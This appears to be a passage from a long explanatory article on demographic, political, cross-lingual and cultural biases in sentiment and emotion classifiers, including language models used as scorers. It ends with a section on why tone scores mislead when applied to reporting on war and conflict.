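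Five tools gave higher scores to sentences about women, and four to sentences about men. For religion, five gave higher scores to sentences about Muslims and four to sentences about Hindus. For nationality, ten gave higher scores to sentences about Bangladeshis and two to sentences about Indians. A developer who picks one of these tools therefore also chooses which group gets higher scores, probably without knowing it.

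The most striking pair of sentences is about talking to an elder sister, whom Bengali Hindus usually call *didi* and Bengali Muslims *apa*. On a scale from 0 to 1, one tool scored the sentence with *didi* at 0.00003 and the one with *apa* at 0.99. This is a serious failure, but the tool generally gave lower scores to sentences about Muslims, so anyone judging it by this pair alone would get the direction of its bias wrong.

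Das and colleagues found no significant relation between a tool's bias and its developers' gender, religion or nationality, but they had this information for only seven tools and could easily have missed a relation. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) tested newer models on the same three kinds of identity. Two language models trained further on the same sentiment dataset had gender gaps in opposite directions, so knowing what data a vendor used would not be enough to predict which group its classifier favors.

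### Scores for athletes' faces

Changing only a person's race in a photograph is harder than changing a name in a sentence. Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, instead compared portraits of professional basketball players, who are similar in age, gender and clothing and all face the camera. She ran the portraits through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API.

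Rhue describes one pair of portraits in The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*. Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, both smiled in their official portraits, and Face++ gave their smiles almost the same score, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100. But Face++ scored Hayward as 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry, and Collison as 39.2% happy and 27% angry. Microsoft's service scored both men as very happy, Hayward at 98% and Collison at 93%.

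Across all 400 portraits, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players on average, and Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous. Rhue found the Face++ gap at every level of smiling. Microsoft's gap appeared only when the expression was ambiguous and disappeared as the smile widened.

Photos of two different men can't be matched as closely as two sentences can. Some players may have posed more sternly than others, and a smile score doesn't capture everything about an expression. Still, such differences can't easily explain a gap between 0.13% and 27% when the same software rates the smiles as equal.

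Newer evidence on video is less dramatic. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports systematic but sometimes modest gender differences in how video-capable language models score emotional intensity. All the models it analyses matched human ratings comparatively poorly on recordings of real parliamentary speeches. This poor match is a bigger obstacle to using their scores than the gender differences are.

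### Why ambiguous cases are worse

Microsoft's pattern is what we'd expect from a classifier that has learned to use group membership as a clue. Suppose that 30% of the training texts that mention group A have a negative label, compared with 20% for group B. For a sentence with no other clue, the share that minimizes the training error is 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B, a gap of 0.10. Now take a sentence whose other words are 99 times as common in negative texts as in the rest. The ideal shares become

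$$\frac{0.30 \times 99}{0.30 \times 99 + 0.70} \approx 0.98, \qquad \frac{0.20 \times 99}{0.20 \times 99 + 0.80} \approx 0.96$$

and the gap is only about 0.02. The clearer the rest of the text, the less the group matters.

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) offers some support for this. Eleven language models assigned priority levels to calls that differed only in a person's religious appearance, gender or race. In six of the 15 scenarios the gap was near zero for every model, and all six described violence in progress, such as a stabbing. The competition entries are also consistent with this, since their gender gaps tended to be larger on sentences without an emotion word. An audit made up mostly of sentences about furious and ecstatic people may therefore underestimate the gap on ordinary messages, which often express only mild emotion.

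Using the group a text mentions makes a classifier more accurate on average if texts that mention some groups really are negative more often. That may be acceptable for estimating the mood of a million posts. But average accuracy is a poor justification when the score affects one person, because a customer who mentions that he is gay would get a lower score than someone who wrote the same complaint without mentioning it. The measured difference between groups may also be wrong, if annotators were quicker to call texts about one group negative.

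### Language models as scorers

Many developers now ask a general language model for a sentiment score, and researchers have begun to audit these models with far more sentences. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news. They asked seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, for the sentiment towards the politician, in six languages. For each sentence they calculated the entropy of the labels,

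$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of names that led to label $k$. If all the names get the same label, $H$ is 0. If three-quarters get "positive" and a quarter "neutral", it is about 0.81.

The average was above 0 for every model in every language. The same sentences got more positive labels when they named politicians of the left and centre, and more negative ones when they named politicians of the right and far right. Larger models were more accurate overall but more politically biased, so there is little reason to expect the problem to fade as models improve. When the researchers replaced the politicians with invented people of the same gender, age and country, the labels varied less and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. The models were evidently using what they had learned about the politicians as well as the content of the sentence.

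*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) is a larger audit that covers politicians, countries and companies, 16 models with downloadable weights, and tasks from sentiment to financial risk. In one template, X circulated an ambitious policy plan, but its funding claims collapsed when partners asked for verification. The right label is "not credible" whether X is Sweden or Algeria. Western countries still got better scores on average than poorer ones, and women in politics got better scores than men. Larger models again had larger gaps, and models trained to follow instructions had smaller ones.

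Those results are easy to misread. For each template, the researchers subtracted the average score over all names and divided by the standard deviation:

$$\delta = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Sweden's overall result of +0.62 therefore means its scores were 0.62 standard deviations above the average country's. If changing the country moves a model's score by only a thousandth, $\sigma$ is tiny and Sweden can still get +0.62. The measure shows which names a model scores higher, but not whether the difference is big enough to change a label.

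GPT-4o-mini is the only closed model in either study, and it's well behind what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now sell. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) found less stereotyping in models that companies offer through an online interface than in models with open weights. But it measured how models fill in blanks in real posts, not how they score sentiment. Closed models may well have smaller sentiment gaps too, but a developer who plans to score sentiment with one should test it first.

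### Templates and real messages

Templates are artificial, and the results can depend on details of the wording. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) tests this by rewriting audit sentences in ways that barely alter their meaning, such as changing "is" to "was" or adding an exclamation mark, and argues that the measured bias is too unstable to rely on. Swapping words in real sentences can leave them making little sense, as when "young" replaces "old" in "Old age is worth waiting for", a sentence from the older bloggers.

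Elbouanani and colleagues provide the best evidence in favor of templates. They measured the same models' gaps on templates and on real sentences from news, tweets and financial texts, and the two sets of gaps had correlations of 0.74 to 0.98. So for these models, templates were a good guide to which names get better scores on real text. But the researchers had a language model rewrite some of the real sentences to remove details that didn't fit every name, which made them more like templates. And because the correlation only compares gaps with other gaps, it doesn't show that a model with larger gaps makes more mistakes on the messages a company receives.

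Customers seldom mention their race or religion when they complain about a router, so a substitution audit might not reflect how a classifier treats them in practice. They do write in different dialects, but the audit can't detect a classifier that scores a dialect unfairly, because both sentences it compares are in the same dialect. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes the Equity Evaluation Corpus as a "stress test rather than a demographic mirror". Failing the test shows that the score responds to something it shouldn't, but not how many of a company's customers this affects. Passing doesn't show that the company treats its customers equally.

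### How a small gap decides a choice

An average gap of 0.01 is harmless in some uses. Suppose a company rejects any draft that scores below 0.60 for positivity, and drafts about Latisha score 0.01 lower than the same drafts about Katie. The name changes the outcome only when Katie's draft scores between 0.60 and 0.61, which is about one draft in a hundred if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

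Ranking is different because a small gap in scores can decide every choice. Suppose a system writes two versions of each success story for the company's website, identical except for the name, and publishes the one with the higher score. If Katie's version scores 0.82 and Latisha's 0.81 every time, all of the first thousand stories it publishes will be about Katie.

If the two drafts also differ in other ways, the better draft sometimes wins whatever the name. Let $g$ be the gap and $s$ the standard deviation of the difference in scores that comes from everything else. If that difference follows a bell curve centred on 0, the chance that Katie's draft wins is

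$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{g}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With a gap of 0.01:

| Typical difference from everything else ($s$) | Katie's draft wins |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 54% |
| 0.03 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 84% |
| 0.003 | more than 99.9% |

The gap therefore matters most when a system chooses among nearly identical texts, as often happens when a language model writes many versions of one answer and a classifier picks the best.

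The difference in scores also matters more when the system selects only a few stories from many. Suppose two equally large groups of stories are equally positive, the scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a classifier adds 0.03 to every story in one group. That group then makes up about 75% of the top tenth and 84% of the top hundredth.

An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect this, since all the stories could still get the correct label, "positive". A developer can check whether names affect the system's choices by swapping them in its own drafts and counting how often its choice changes. Replacing every name with a neutral placeholder before scoring would remove this gap, but it would not help when other words reveal the group, as when a customer writes that he and his husband have been without internet since Tuesday.

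## Scores in languages other than English

A company with customers in several countries may want to score all their messages on one scale. A service can translate each message into English and score the translation, use one model trained on many languages, or use a separate model for each language.

A model may misread the language, for example by missing a "not", though better models make fewer such mistakes. But even a model that reads as accurately as a native speaker can give the same score to people who are not equally satisfied, because one community may express satisfaction more warmly than another.

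### Translating first

Mohammad, Salameh and Kiritchenko (2015), in *How Translation Alters Sentiment*, measured how much sentiment survives translation from Arabic into English. They compared human and machine translations of 1,199 online posts in Levantine dialect, which is common in Syria. People and classifiers then labelled each version positive, negative or neutral. The table shows how often these labels matched those that Arabic speakers gave the original posts.

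| Version of the post | Human readers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original Arabic | 73.8% | 65.3% |
| Human translation | 71.3% | 67.7% |
| Machine translation | 57.2% | 62.1% |

The 73.8% is how often the Arabic annotators agreed with one another, so human translation lowered English readers' scores very little. Machine translation lowered them much more. The classifier scored higher than those readers, but it had the advantage of being trained on machine-translated posts with the original Arabic labels. For example, the translation software consistently turned a phrase meaning "Oh God, grant victory to" into "God forsake". English readers called those posts negative, but the classifier had learned that "God forsake" was a sign of a positive post. A company that sends translations to a ready-made English service doesn't get the benefit of this training, so its results may be worse than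 62.1%.

One post contained an idiom that literally means "let them be loved by a gecko" and expresses disgust or anger. The human translator left it out, and English readers labelled the rest neutral. Another post read, "she does not know what cleanliness means". Translation software dropped the negation and produced "and you know what, i mean, the cleanliness", which readers labelled positive. The software also turned a bitter remark that relatives can hurt like scorpion bites into nonsense about relatives and a clock, because the Arabic word for scorpions can also mean clock hands.

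Five years later, *Is it Great or Terrible?* (2020) still warned that online translation tools could lose or reverse the sentiment of Arabic reviews. Translation has improved a lot since then, and a current language model would probably get the cleanliness post right.

### One model for many languages

Developers can avoid translation by training a model on text from many languages, so that it learns to represent words with similar meanings in similar ways. They then train it to classify sentiment using labelled English reviews and use it on, say, Japanese text, without collecting Japanese labels.

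A sentiment model trained on English works in another language only as far as people express sentiment the same way in both. A Japanese customer who responds to a proposed solution with *chotto muzukashii desu*, literally "it's a little difficult", is often politely refusing it. In an English review, the same words would describe a minor inconvenience, so a model that learned sentiment from English reviews may miss the refusal.

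*Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether multilingual models force other languages' emotion words into an English pattern. A language model represents each word or phrase as a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists shows how differently the model treats them. The study measured the distances between 271 emotion words in English, and between their translations in Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Switching from a separate model for each language to a shared multilingual model raised the correlation with the English distances from 0.06 to 0.49 for Japanese, from 0.22 to 0.63 for Spanish, and from 0.21 to 0.44 for Chinese.

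Those increases are weaker evidence than they look, because separate models trained on different texts would differ somewhat even if the languages had identical emotion words. The words were also machine-translated from English, and the 271 English words became only 210 different Chinese ones. The shared model's English pattern stayed close to that of the English-only model (0.76), while the patterns for the other three languages changed much more (0.32 to 0.38), which is better evidence that English dominates the shared model.

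A model shared across languages can also add bias. In *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023) ran substitution audits in Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, German and English. They compared single-language models, each trained on 200,000 Amazon reviews in its own language, with a multilingual model trained on over 2 million English reviews. The multilingual model usually had larger score gaps between groups.

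To find out why, the researchers also trained multilingual models on reviews in the target language. In most cases these models already had the larger gaps, so the English reviews could not be the main cause. One of them wrongly gave the lowest possible score to many German sentences about minorities. For gender in Spanish and German, however, the single-language models had the larger gaps. The researchers had predicted this because grammar marks gender strongly in those languages, and a model trained on one of them alone may pay more attention to it.

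The average gap did not always show how bad the errors were. In Chinese, the single-language model and the one trained on English reviews had similar average gender gaps. But when a change of gender altered the score, the single-language model's score usually moved by one point on the five-point scale, while the other model's often jumped from one end to the other. All these models were small by current standards, so the results are better evidence that transfer needs testing than of how large the gaps are today.

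### A separate model for each language

A model trained on labels from Arabic speakers can learn what the gecko idiom means. But Arabic has many dialects, and a model trained on one may misclassify text in another. Standard Arabic negates a verb with a separate word, while Egyptian Arabic often attaches the negation to both ends of the verb, so *agabni* means "I liked it" and *ma-agabni-sh* means "I didn't like it". A model trained only on the standard form may detect the verb but miss the negation around it.

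Mohammad and colleagues gave their Arabic classifier a list of sentiment words that they built from tweets containing 483 known dialect words. The list raised accuracy on the Levantine posts from 62.0% to 65.3%, more than either of the two other lists they tried. It made no difference on 2,000 tweets from Syria, perhaps because those tweets had a less varied vocabulary and the classifier could learn enough from them without the list.

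Informal spelling adds to the problem. One post used a stretched-out dialect spelling of "sleeping" to complain that a match was boring. The translation software didn't recognise the word and left a gap, so the complaint became neutral in translation.

Many people also mix languages within a message. Suppose a customer in Delhi writes, "Great service yaar, teen din se internet nahi hai." The second half is Hindi in Latin letters and means "there's been no internet for three days". If the classifier labels the whole message as English, it may not be able to process the Hindi words, and it will probably score the message as positive because of "Great service". If it translates only the Hindi half, it may still miss the sarcasm, which depends on both halves. A company with customers like this should test the classifier on their real messages, because good results in English and Hindi separately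 don't show that it can classify messages that mix them.

### The best and worst languages

Training or testing a model in a language requires labelled examples, and most languages have few. For *BRIGHTER*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages and had fluent speakers label them for six perceived emotions: anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy and surprise. A text could have several labels or none.

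*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used these texts and added four languages. The organisers ranked entries by *F1*, which combines precision $P$, the share of a model's labels that are right, with recall $R$, the share of the true labels that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Each score is an average across the emotions, where 1 is perfect. The table gives the best score in ten of the languages, with and without training examples in that language.

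| Language | Source of the texts | With examples | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Written for the dataset | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| Russian | Social media | 0.901 | 0.906 |
| English | Social media | 0.823 | 0.797 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | Social media | 0.683 | 0.629 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | News, social media | 0.674 | 0.674 |
| Moroccan Arabic | News, social media | 0.629 | 0.632 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | News, social media | 0.548 | 0.555 |
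| Yoruba | News | 0.461 | 0.360 |
| Swahili | News, social media | 0.386 | 0.381 |
| Emakhuwa | News, social media | 0.325 | 0.210 |

The highest score was in Hindi and the lowest in Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. BRIGHTER gave five older language models eight examples each, and the same two languages came first and last. The best score among the five models was about 0.80 in Hindi and about 0.20 in Emakhuwa.

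Language only partly explains the ranking. Annotators made up the Hindi sentences to express emotion about a given topic, such as family, and about 80% of those in the test have only one label. A news report from Nigeria may express emotion far less directly. The difference between Brazilian and Mozambican Portuguese could also come from the dialect or the news texts.

The comparison with Emakhuwa is fairer because its texts are translations of the Mozambican Portuguese ones. The best score was 0.548 in Portuguese and 0.325 in Emakhuwa, and since the content was nearly the same, the language itself was probably a large part of the difficulty. The two datasets have identical reliability figures, which suggests that the creators copied the Portuguese labels to the Emakhuwa texts. If so, the Emakhuwa scores depend on the assumption that translation preserved the emotion.

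The winning entries used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Luna, on ten datasets in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. The models had to choose one of four emotions, so the scores are not comparable with those in the table. GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.706 without training on the datasets. Its best and worst results were both in German, 0.854 on the BRIGHTER texts and 0.502 on a set of Facebook posts. The Facebook score is low partly because fear counted for a quarter of it but hardly appeared in the posts. Even so, a company could infer little from a single German score about how well a model would classify its own messages.

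A weaker model can match a stronger one when it is trained on labeled texts similar to those it will classify. Piccolo and colleagues trained a small multilingual model on examples from the dataset they tested it on, and it averaged 0.717, about the same as GPT-6 Luna. When they trained it on a different dataset, it averaged 0.553.

All five languages have plenty of training text, so the results don't show how well GPT-6 Luna performs in Emakhuwa or Yoruba. Another recent competition, *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026), asked for numerical scores of how pleasant and how intense the feeling towards a particular target was. It found that this is still difficult, especially in languages with few resources.

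A vendor's list of supported languages is weak evidence that its model works in all of them. *Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data* (Borisov, 2026) describes emotion models from tabularis.ai that cover 23 languages and were trained on over a million synthetic texts. Borisov compared their output with human labels only in English, Arabic and Spanish, so a customer would have to do the comparison for the other 20.

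### When every label is right

One of the Arabic posts was a prayer asking God to have mercy on the dead and cure the sick. The Arabic annotators all called it positive, but most of the English readers called its translation negative. Both groups gave a reasonable answer by their own standards, and since the translation was accurate, a better translator would not have made them agree.

Mohammad and colleagues asked a judge fluent in Arabic and English to explain 100 cases in which a human translation had changed the label. The judge blamed cultural differences in 73 cases and bad translation in 41, sometimes giving both reasons. For 100 machine translations of posts from the same collection, the figures were 10 for cultural differences and 95 for bad translation. The researchers had picked cases where the Arabic annotators agreed strongly and the English classifier had recovered the original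 label, so these shares don't apply to posts in general. But they suggest that as translation improves, more of the remaining disagreement will be cultural.

In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a test from situations that may evoke different emotions in different cultures. They translated 1,166 short English scenarios into six other languages and asked native speakers how the person in each would feel. In one example, white lanterns suggest mourning to people in East Asia, while people elsewhere may find the scene peaceful or even festive. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, chose the native speakers' answer in 61.8% of the English scenarios and 29.6% of the Japanese ones. The researchers deliberately kept scenarios that seemed likely to divide cultures, so the test doesn't show how often cultures differ over ordinary messages.

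The low Japanese score also doesn't show whether the model misread the text or expected a Western reaction. Another model, Gemma 3, did better on Japanese scenarios with pictures when the instructions were in English (44%) than when they were in Japanese (30%). It evidently had more information about Japanese reactions than it used when instructed in Japanese. Havaldar and colleagues had found something similar in GPT-4. When they asked it in English how someone living in Japan would feel about confronting a friend at the friend's home, it answered "nervous and anxious", but when they asked in Japanese, it called the confrontation fun and exciting. Newer models may depend less on the language of the instructions. In tests by Piccolo and colleagues, the leading systems' results changed by less than one point out of 100 when the instructions were in the language of the text instead of Italian.

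Native speakers' labels still describe what people express, and norms for expressing emotion differ between cultures. Havaldar and colleagues cite psychological research finding that Americans show pride openly while people in Japan tend to hold it back. Suppose two employees are equally proud of winning a prize. The American writes, "I'm so proud of this!" and the Japanese employee writes that she was lucky to have good colleagues. Native readers could correctly label the first message as strong pride and the second as mild gratitude. A model that reproduced both labels would then give the two employees very different pride scores.

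### Evidence that separates misreading from different norms

A simple model of the problem treats the score $S$ as a straight-line function of the feeling $F$, with different constants for each language $L$:

$$S = a_L + b_L F + \varepsilon$$

Scores are comparable between two languages only if the languages have the same $a_L$ and the same $b_L$. If $a_L$ differs, equally happy people get different average scores. If $b_L$ differs, the same improvement in how people feel raises the score more in one language than in the other.

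To find out whether a difference comes from misreading or from norms of expression, a company could run an experiment with bilingual customers who have just had the same internet outage. It would randomly choose the language in which each customer describes the outage. Random assignment makes the two groups equally annoyed on average, so any consistent gap in their scores must come from the language or the scoring. Bilingual annotators would then rate the original messages on the same scale. Suppose the classifier's average is −0.5 in English and −0.3 in Japanese:

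- If the annotators also average −0.5 and −0.3, the Japanese messages really do express less annoyance, and a model that reads better won't close the gap.
- If the annotators average −0.5 in both languages, the classifier is misreading the Japanese messages.

Both could happen at once, in which case the annotators' gap would be between 0 and 0.2. The experiment is imperfect because bilingual people may write differently from people who speak only one language, especially when they use their weaker language. Questionnaires would be easier to collect, but people from different cultures may also use rating scales differently, so a gap between questionnaire and classifier scores could come from either the questionnaire or the classifier.

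### Comparing and adding scores

Suppose a phone company has equal numbers of Spanish-speaking and Japanese-speaking customers, and its classifier agrees perfectly with native readers in both languages. Suppose also that, on a scale from 0 to 1, Spanish scores equal the customers' true satisfaction, but Japanese scores are always 0.2 too low because those customers express themselves with more restraint. The company then improves its chatbot.

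| | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| True satisfaction before | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Score before | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| True satisfaction after | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Score after | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The scores correctly show that satisfaction rose by 0.05 among Spanish speakers and 0.10 among Japanese speakers, but they rank the two groups in the wrong order. A manager relying on them to help the less satisfied group would move staff from the Spanish line to the Japanese one, both before and after the improvement.

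Adding the scores together is harmless if the same customers write the same number of messages whatever the system does. The offset then lowers the total for every possible action by the same amount, so the best action still has the highest total. This becomes a problem when the system can influence who writes. Suppose it has room for 100 more customers. Each Spanish speaker would add 0.55 to the total and each Japanese speaker 0.50, so the system would get a higher total by taking Spanish speakers, even though the Japanese speakers would be more satisfied.

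An average can also reward the system for driving people away. With 100 customers in each group after the improvement, the average score is 0.525. If half the Japanese speakers leave, it becomes

$$\frac{100 \times 0.55 + 50 \times 0.50}{150} \approx 0.533$$

The score has gone up although nobody is more satisfied, and the true average among the remaining customers has fallen from 0.625 to 0.60.

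If $b_L$ differs too, adding scores can mislead the system even when the customers stay the same. Suppose Japanese scores rise only half as much as satisfaction does. The improvement of 0.10 for Japanese speakers would then count for no more than the improvement of 0.05 for Spanish speakers, and a system choosing between the two would not favor the larger one.

The company could remove the offset by subtracting each language's average score, much as Cowen and colleagues rescaled facial expressions to each country's own average and spread. It could then see whether a customer is unusually unhappy compared with others who write in the same language. But this would also remove real differences between the groups. Both would average 0, so the company couldn't see that its Spanish-speaking customers were less satisfied. To compare the groups, it would have to estimate the offset, for example with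 the bilingual experiment, or use a measure that doesn't depend on how people write, such as how many customers had to call again about the same fault.

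## Scores on text about war and conflict

A product review is easy to score because its wording usually matches both the writer's opinion and the events described. A customer who writes that her new kettle is wonderful is using positive words, approves of the kettle, and is describing a good event in which nobody was hurt. A classifier trained on reviews, as Microsoft says its model was, did not have to distinguish between these.

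In text about a war, tone can be a poor guide to what the author supports or what happened to anyone. A soldier can write cheerfully about killing people, and a doctor can write in fury because she wants the killing to stop. A classifier's score has the same limit even if it matches every native reader's judgement of the tone.

### Four sentences from one war

The sentences and tone scores in this table are invented. The scores are what a careful reader might give on a scale from −1 to 1.

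| Sentence | Tone | Author's stance | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our heroes won a glorious victory at the river, and 400 of the enemy will never go home." | 0.8 | For the army, against the enemy | 400 deaths |
| "The ceasefire begins at 06:00 on Friday." | 0.0 | None stated | Fewer deaths to come |
| "With love and sorrow we remember Anna, our teacher, who died in Sunday's shelling." | −0.3 | For Anna, no side in the war stated | One death |
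| "The slaughter of 60 villagers was a vile crime, and the men who ordered it must stand trial." | −0.9 | Against the killers | 60 deaths |

A system that selects the most positive text would choose the battle report, which describes the most deaths and celebrates them. It would rank the ceasefire sentence lower, although only that sentence has good news for people on both sides. A news app that hid everything scoring below −0.25 to keep its readers cheerful would show the battle report but hide the mourning notice and the condemnation.

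Treating negative text as a sign of harm doesn't work either. It would flag the teacher's death and the massacre but miss the 400 dead soldiers. It would also treat the condemnation as the worst of the four texts, though its author wants to punish a massacre and publishing it might help prevent another.

Stance is different from harm too. A classifier that perfectly detected support for the army would still put the battle report at the top.

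Annotators can record these things separately, as they did for the collection of Russian news described in *RuSentNE-2023* (Golubev, Rusnachenko and Loukachevitch, 2023). One sentence in the collection is a real counterpart to the mourning notice. After the playwright Dario Fo died, Italy's prime minister, Matteo Renzi, said that the country had lost a major cultural figure. The annotators gave the sentence three labels that a single sentiment score can't express together: positive for Renzi's attitude to Fo, negative for Renzi's emotional state, and negative for the effect on Fo.

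### When tone stands in for stance

Political scientists have tested how a study's conclusions change when researchers use tone as a measure of stance. They used American political arguments, not war text, but these also mix anger with taking sides. One collection contained tweets about Brett Kavanaugh, whom the Senate was considering for the US Supreme Court in 2018 when a professor accused him of sexual assault. His opponents were angry about the alleged assault, and his supporters about the accusation and the delay in his confirmation. When the researchers labelled tone and stance by hand, the two correlated at only 0.03.

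Tone doesn't reveal whether someone supports a military action when both sides are equally angry. Suppose 1,000 people tweet about an air strike. Half support it and half oppose it, and on each side 450 write angrily and 50 write positively. A flawless tone classifier labels 900 tweets negative and 100 positive. Someone who reads "negative" as "against the strike" and "positive" as "for the strike" will be right about 450 opponents and 50 supporters, or 500 of the 1,000 tweets, which is no better than a coin toss.

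The researchers trained one BERT language model on tone labels and another on stance labels. The table gives the models' F1 scores on the Kavanaugh tweets and on 7,146 survey answers that mentioned Donald Trump.

| | Trump survey answers | Kavanaugh tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between tone and stance | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Trained on tone, tested on tone | 0.875 | 0.954 |
| Trained on tone, tested on stance | 0.724 | Little better than chance |
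| Trained on stance, tested on stance | 0.854 | 0.938 |

The model detected tone better in the Kavanaugh tweets than in the survey answers, but it detected stance much worse. Making a sentiment classifier more accurate therefore doesn't solve the problem, because it would still be measuring tone rather than stance.

The researchers then tested whether conservatives were more likely than liberals to support Kavanaugh, a conservative judge. The hand-labelled stances clearly showed that they were, and the model trained on stance gave nearly the same result. The relationship disappeared when the researchers used the model trained on tone. Anyone relying on that model would have concluded that Americans across the political spectrum disliked him.

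The errors were smaller where tone and stance were related. In the survey answers, and in tweets about the 2017 Women's March, tone scores showed the correct direction of the link between ideology and opinion but understated its strength. Individual labels could still be misleading. Many supporters of the march wrote angrily about the new government, so a tweet with negative language was more likely to come from a supporter than an opponent.

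### Tweets about Russia and Ukraine

Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík (2024), in *Fine-tuning multilingual language models in Twitter/X sentiment analysis*, found signs of the same substitution in tweets about the war in Ukraine. They collected 34,124 tweets in Czech, Slovak, Polish and Hungarian from the first half of 2023, using the keywords Ukraine, Russia, Zelensky and Putin. Annotators labelled a sample of about 5,750 as positive, neutral or negative towards one of the two countries. The researchers trained five open models on three-quarters of the sample and tested them on the rest. They also tested GPT-4, which they could only prompt.

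The models tended to classify tweets by their general tone instead of their attitude to the country. They had particular trouble with tweets that mentioned bombing or attacks but were neutral or favourable towards the country. For example, they misclassified some tweets that supported Ukraine and expressed bitterness about Russia or the war.

One tweet asked why Russia would attack Poland, and whether for profit or for fun. The annotators took this as a defence of Russia, but Llama 3 labelled it negative towards Russia. Another tweet accused the West of wanting to break up Russia and plunder its raw materials, and added that the Russians were resisting. This tweet is pro-Russian but uses hostile language, and GPT-4 labelled it negative towards Russia.

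Other errors don't fit this pattern. Llama 3 labelled a tweet as positive towards Ukraine even though the tweet claimed that Ukraine had always been Russian territory and always would be. Filip and colleagues didn't label tone separately, so they can't say how many of the mistakes came from it. They based their explanation on reading the errors, which is weaker evidence than the American test, where every text had both labels.

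If the explanation is right, it matters most after events such as a heavy bombardment, when people who sympathise with Ukraine write about bombs and dead children. A company that used such a model to track support for Ukraine could see measured support fall while sympathy was rising.

### Who holds the opinion

Reports of a conflict usually mention several parties with opinions about one another, and a classifier has to attach each opinion to the right party. Golubev and colleagues ran a competition on this task. Entrants received single sentences from Russian news, each with one person, organisation, country, profession or nationality marked. They had to say whether the sentence expressed a positive, negative or neutral attitude towards it.

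A program that always answered "neutral" would have been right in 74% of the 1,947 test cases. The organisers therefore ranked entries by the average F1 for the positive and negative labels, on which such a program would score 0. The best entry scored 0.67. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, scored 0.60 using machine translations into English, without any training on the task.

Golubev and colleagues examined the sentences that all or nearly all of the nine final entries got wrong. One said that Azerbaijan would put more pressure on international organisations over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region Azerbaijan and Armenia have fought over. Eight models labelled this negative towards Azerbaijan, but Azerbaijan is applying the pressure, and nobody in the sentence criticises it. ChatGPT labelled it correctly, explaining that the sentence only stated a fact about the government's intentions.

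The models made the opposite mistake with an announcement that the Obama administration would keep cooperating with an Israeli politician. Most labelled it positive towards the administration, although the administration was the one showing goodwill. In both cases the models detected an attitude but assigned it to the party that held it instead of the party it was about. In a war report, the same mistake could give a negative score to an army for hating a village, or to a villager for being afraid.

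Some of the errors may be disputes about labels. Annotators agreed on 84% of the sentences that were labelled twice, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. The organisers also removed sentences with conflicting labels, which made the competition easier than classifying real war reporting in that respect. In one of the removed sentences, Israel opposed Iran and Syria counted it as an ally, so there was no single sentiment towards Iran. Reports of a war contain many such sentences.

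### The same statement about two countries

*BIPOLAR* (Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík, 2025) used a kind of substitution audit to test sentiment scores for statements about the war in Ukraine. The statements covered 15 kinds of event, such as threats, protests and assaults, with positive and negative versions of each. Every statement appeared once with Russia as the actor and once with Ukraine. Five language models (Llama 3, Mistral, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.0) scored the sentiment of each text from 0 to 100.

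All five models scored Ukraine higher than Russia on average, for both positive and negative statements. Llama 3 had the smallest gap. On negative statements, Mistral's gaps added up to about five times Llama 3's. But all five models scored Russia higher on positive statements about fighting.

The prompt asked for the sentiment of the text, and the two versions differed only in the country, so a score that measured only tone would have been the same for both. Whether the gap is an error depends on what the developer wants to know. Russia invaded Ukraine, so "Russia attacks" and "Ukraine attacks" describe different acts, and a developer interested in who is to blame might want different scores. But a developer who believes the score measures only tone would unknowingly be using one that also reflects a judgement about the war.

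The researchers also told the models to answer as a citizen of one country or the other. When answering as Ukrainians, all the models gave much lower scores to the same positive statements about Russia. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so a developer would need to repeat the test on current ones.

### Fear in the news and neutral reports of death

Emotion labels are also hard to interpret in war reporting. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an open emotion model on about 22,000 BBC and *Guardian* articles. The articles were published from 2020 to 2024 and covered Russia and Ukraine or Israel and the Palestinians. The model's possible labels were anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral.

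Fear was the most common label for the coverage of Israel and Hamas, reaching nearly 47% among the BBC articles that a separate model had classed as right-leaning. In the coverage of Ukraine, "neutral" was also prominent, at more than 35% of the *Guardian*'s left-leaning and centrist articles.

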